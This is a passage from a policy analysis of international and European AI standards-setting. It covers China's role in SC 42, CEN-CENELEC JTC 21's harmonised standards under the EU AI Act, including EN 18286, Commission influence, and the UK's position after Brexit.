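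Europe adopted part 1, the overview of the series, as well as the Chinese-led part 4 (CEN, *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, 2025). In 2024 the project editors of parts 2, 5 and 6 came from Japan, South Korea and the United States. Part 4 is a Chinese contribution to a shared series, and its usefulness depends partly on the other parts.

The second half of Fan's claim is much less certain. Under the EU's AI Act, following a European standard gives a company a legal presumption of conformity only if the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. CEN's approval alone does not create that presumption, and Fan did not mention a citation. A company or auditor could still refer to the standard voluntarily, which may be all that Fan meant.

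### Strategy and influence

These numbers probably reflect a deliberate strategy. The mirror committee openly aims to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and take leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. It also wants other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks, including tests for artificial general intelligence. Sun said China had moved from active participation to leadership. Most governments with a large AI industry probably have similar ambitions.

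It is harder to show that the strategy gives China control, because other countries' experts can rewrite a Chinese draft and their national bodies can vote it down. The 23 votes for the generative AI proposal could reflect the economic pressure that the White House alleged in 2023, but the countries that voted for it could just as well have wanted guidance on a new technology.

China's share of the editing work also looks ordinary and does not suggest that it dominates the committee. SC 42 made 27 appointments when it confirmed existing project editors in Versailles. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, South Korea had three, and China and the United States had two each. Both Chinese appointments were for documents published that year. The list understates every country's work because it leaves out new projects and editors who did not need confirming.

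China did not object to or abstain on any of the resolutions in Versailles, unlike the United Kingdom and the United States. It may have gone along with other countries' proposals to win support for its own, or it may simply have had no complaints.

China's clearest gain has been influence over SC 42's agenda. It has persuaded the committee to take up subjects that Chinese companies care about, in one case over American and British objections. There is much less evidence that the finished documents change what companies do, in China or elsewhere. China's mirror committee has 344 standards in the national system and eleven projects in SC 42, which suggests that its priority is domestic work.

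China is also promoting its national standards abroad without going through ISO or IEC. The regulator and the industry ministry plan to translate 78 of them into 12 languages (the number of international standards is also 78, by coincidence). An initial batch of 15 includes versions in English, Khmer and Lao, and China has begun joint projects on AI standards with Cambodia and Laos. If those governments use the translations in their own rules, Chinese standards could take effect there without a vote in SC 42.

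## Europe and the United Kingdom: many votes and a separate set of rules

Like China, European countries write AI standards both in SC 42 and outside it. Some of the European standards carry more legal weight because they support the EU's AI Act.

SC 42's members are countries, so Germany, France and the United Kingdom vote separately and the European Union has no vote. ISO lists the European Commission among the 26 organisations in SC 42's closest category of liaison. At least eight of the 26 are European, including a trade union confederation and a small-business association. The European Parliament has a more limited status and takes part only in individual working groups.

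### The German and British committees

DIN's mirror committee on AI follows European work as well as SC 42. DIN (2026) assigns the German version of a European quality management standard to subgroup NA 043-01-42-02. The "01-42" appears to come from JTC 1/SC 42, although a European committee wrote the standard. BSI's committee, ART/1, also covers both European work and SC 42. BSI does not charge its committee members, while DIN asks most participating organisations to contribute to the costs.

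Experts from both countries did a large share of SC 42's early editing. In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for eleven documents, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists four of the appointments as British, two as German, two as French and none as American. The two German editors had especially important texts. Wei Wei edited ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, and Peter Deussen edited ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management. China has since adopted the terminology standard and borrowed from the risk management standard for a national one. The appointments do not show how much of either text reflects German views.

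The British editors worked on bias, software quality, machine learning systems and the governance of AI. A German, Janna Lingenfelder, also convened the joint group on governance for a time. In November 2024 both convenors of the joint group on testing were British, one for SC 42 and the other for the software engineering committee that shares the work.

### Do European countries vote together?

The European bodies have enough votes to block any standard, but they did not act together on the resolutions in Versailles. They may coordinate more closely in votes on finished drafts, where more is at stake.

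In 2022 the European Commission complained that member states, standards bodies and industries "do not effectively coordinate" their international work. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026), a study in the Journal of Standardisation, also found less coordination among European bodies than outsiders might assume. Interviewees said the EU was wary of interfering openly because this might anger participants from elsewhere. One, from a civil society group, attributed this to deference to the United States. An expert forum set up by the Commission has recommended more funding for European experts and a database to track them.

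### JTC 21 and the Vienna Agreement

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The Act describes the results providers must achieve and leaves much of the detail to standards. In May 2023, before the Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

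The two organisations gave the work to their joint committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, whose secretariat is at Danish Standards. It has more than 1,000 experts, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC committee. Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 JTC 21 projects in November 2025, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards.

A harmonised standard goes through the usual drafting and national votes. The Commission then decides whether it meets the requirements of the Act and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity. A company can comply in another way, but it must then produce its own evidence.

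ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement, the Frankfurt Agreement. Under these agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt a finished international standard, with or without changes. They can also develop a text jointly with ISO and IEC. One side leads the drafting, the other comments, and the members of both vote in parallel. Each side counts its own votes, and the European count, unlike SC 42's, gives larger countries more weight.

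SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in October 2021. A year later, it set up an ad hoc group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop jointly.

European adoption also creates an obligation that ISO and IEC do not impose. A country can vote for an SC 42 standard and then ignore it at home, as China may do with its own specification on generative AI. But when CEN and CENELEC approve a European standard, all their members, from 34 countries, must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, even if they voted against it. A single European adoption can therefore make an SC 42 text the national standard across most of Europe.

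The two committees' work overlaps considerably. Hennessy and Mügge found about 20 SC 42 projects on JTC 21's work plan marked as contributing to harmonised standards. But Europe has mostly written its own texts for the most important legal duties. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard on quality management, lists itself and nine others as the main standards for the Act. Only two of the ten, on logging events in AI systems and evaluating language processing, have an ISO/IEC number.

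Working alone can also be faster. Adam Leon Smith, one of SC 42's British editors in 2020, pointed out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the "home-grown" draft on quality management had overtaken the joint draft on logging. The logging draft was still waiting for its ballot, he wrote, although the experts had already reached consensus.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and SC 42 already had a standard that looked suitable. ISO/IEC 42001 covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and regular review. CEN and CENELEC had adopted it as an ordinary European standard, which BSI publishes as BS EN ISO/IEC 42001.

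Two JTC 21 members told Hennessy and Mügge that the committee did not consider ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient for the EU AI Act because the standard treats risk as a matter for the organisation's operations, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They also said that the standard applies to an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which each organisation sets for itself. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment.

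Suppose a company sells software that unfairly ranks older job applicants lower. If the company considered only its own objectives, it might weigh the chances of a lawsuit or a lost customer and accept the risk. Under the draft's definition, the unfair treatment is itself a harm, even if the company never loses any money. To judge its severity, the company would consider how many applicants it affects, whether anyone can repair the damage, and whether any of them are especially vulnerable.

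In practice the two standards are closer than these definitions suggest. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, so a company following it could not overlook the older applicants. However, it gives the company more freedom in deciding how to respond. The draft measures success by compliance with the law and defines "quality" accordingly. It notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes customers' expectations. The biased ranking software would not count as quality under the draft, even if the employer were happy with it.

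The European definition of risk also has precedents in ISO and IEC. The draft takes its definition of a hazard from an ISO/IEC guide on product safety, and its definition of risk control from another on medical devices. JTC 21 was choosing between two approaches that already existed within ISO and IEC.

In addition to the usual parts of a management system, the draft requires a provider to:

- write a strategy for complying with the Act, including the measures it will use to meet each of the essential requirements, such as human oversight and cybersecurity
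- make a specific role responsible for approving the measures that control risk
- monitor its systems after they go on the market and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents
- review its quality management if an investigation into a serious incident finds it inadequate
- keep the documentation available to the authorities in an official EU language

An annex recommends that providers consult people whose rights an AI system could affect, starting before design begins, but does not require it.

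The draft keeps much of ISO/IEC 42001. It adapts the standard's sections on leadership, policy and objectives, and copies its rules for recording failures unchanged. Some parts of the draft, including the compliance strategy, have no counterpart in the SC 42 standard. JTC 21 also took several machine learning definitions from SC 42's terminology standard, but it used the Act's definition of an AI system. SC 42's work has therefore reached European regulation in a form that SC 42 does not control.

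### One finished standard and later deadlines

CEN-CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. It was the first standard completed in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

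However, one standard covers only part of the law. Under the draft, a provider is presumed to conform to the risk management part of Article 17 only if it also has a risk management system that meets Article 9. JTC 21 has been writing a separate standard for such systems.

In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC had already taken the unusual step of pausing its normal consensus process for six of the most delayed drafts. It gave them to a small drafting group, which was to finish the texts before they returned to the regular working groups. National bodies in Europe and the United States expressed concern.

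The EU also gave companies more time by amending the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, originally due to start in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A provider of hiring software can therefore use EN 18286 for more than a year before the law requires a quality management system.

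### How far the Commission should go

Hennessy and Mügge examined more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record to study how the European Commission influences standards organisations. They identified six kinds of influence, ranging from legal recognition and funding to persuasion and threats. The Commission has the most power over the three European organisations: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. EU law gives them the exclusive right to develop harmonised standards, and the Commission provides part of their income. ISO and IEC could continue without the EU's recognition, so the Commission has to rely mainly on persuasion with them.

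The Commission has been more involved in AI standards than it usually is in standardisation. Its officials follow JTC 21's discussions, and it assesses the finished standards itself, a task it normally leaves to outside consultants. Interviewees also said that Commission officials had intervened in both JTC 21 and SC 42 when drafts conflicted with the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat these reports of intervention cautiously because they come from few sources and the meetings are confidential. It is also unclear whether the Commission pushed for the small drafting group.

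According to the study, such interference may damage the legitimacy of European standards. This concern is reasonable and matters for SC 42 too, because experts from the United States or Japan have less reason to spend years on a joint text if they expect the Commission to insist on changes at the end.

A harmonised standard has legal consequences, and some of the choices in it are political. Engineers can measure how often hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide how much unfairness society should accept. It is hard to see why a private committee should make the final decision on that.

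The openness of JTC 21 is also in dispute. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the public could not see who sat on the committee or read its working group's minutes, and that large technology companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* records a decision of 25 November 2026 that found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still asked for improvements.

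The European process is more open than the international one in one respect, which is that certain groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses have a right to join CEN-CENELEC committees. One of them, the consumer organisation ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). At ISO and IEC, each committee decides whether to admit such groups. Some have refused, though SC 42 has accepted both the European trade unions and the small business association.

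The case for public control is strongest when the Commission decides whether to cite a standard, because that decision is public and member states and the European Parliament can object to it. It is much harder to hold officials accountable for comments they make in a confidential drafting meeting.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and clearer rules on when it may use "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself, as a back-up (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Using common specifications would make the Commission clearly responsible for the rules, but frequent use would leave less for the standards bodies to decide.

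### Britain after Brexit

BSI remained a full member of CEN and CENELEC after the United Kingdom left the EU. The two organisations already had members from non-EU countries such as Norway and Switzerland, and they changed their membership rules so that BSI could stay. BSI therefore has the same duty as DIN to adopt European standards. EN 18286 became a British standard in 2026 even though the AI Act does not apply to products sold only in Britain. BSI promotes it as a way to gain the Act's presumption of conformity, which is useful to British companies that sell to the EU.

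Britain has less influence over harmonised standards than its full membership suggests. Under a 2022 amendment to EU law, only national standards bodies that EU member states have notified to the Commission can make decisions on standards the Commission requests. BSI's experts can still help write these standards, but BSI cannot take part in the decisions. In SC 42, by contrast, its vote counts as much as Germany's.

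The British government has also tried to bring more people into standards work through the AI Standards Hub, which opened in October 2022 with government funding. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, leads it in partnership with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The Hub runs a searchable database of AI standards, including drafts, and offers training, research and events for people who have never sat on a committee. It does not write standards or vote on them. Unlike NIST's zero drafts, it prepares newcomers to take part in the formal process.

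The Hub's effect on SC 42 is hard to detect. Britain had four of the editing appointments that SC 42 renewed in 2020, two years before the Hub opened, and four again in Versailles in 2024. But editors tend to be experienced, so these appointments are a poor measure of a programme for beginners. A better measure would be how many of the Hub's users have joined ART/1, and how many of them are still attending a year later.
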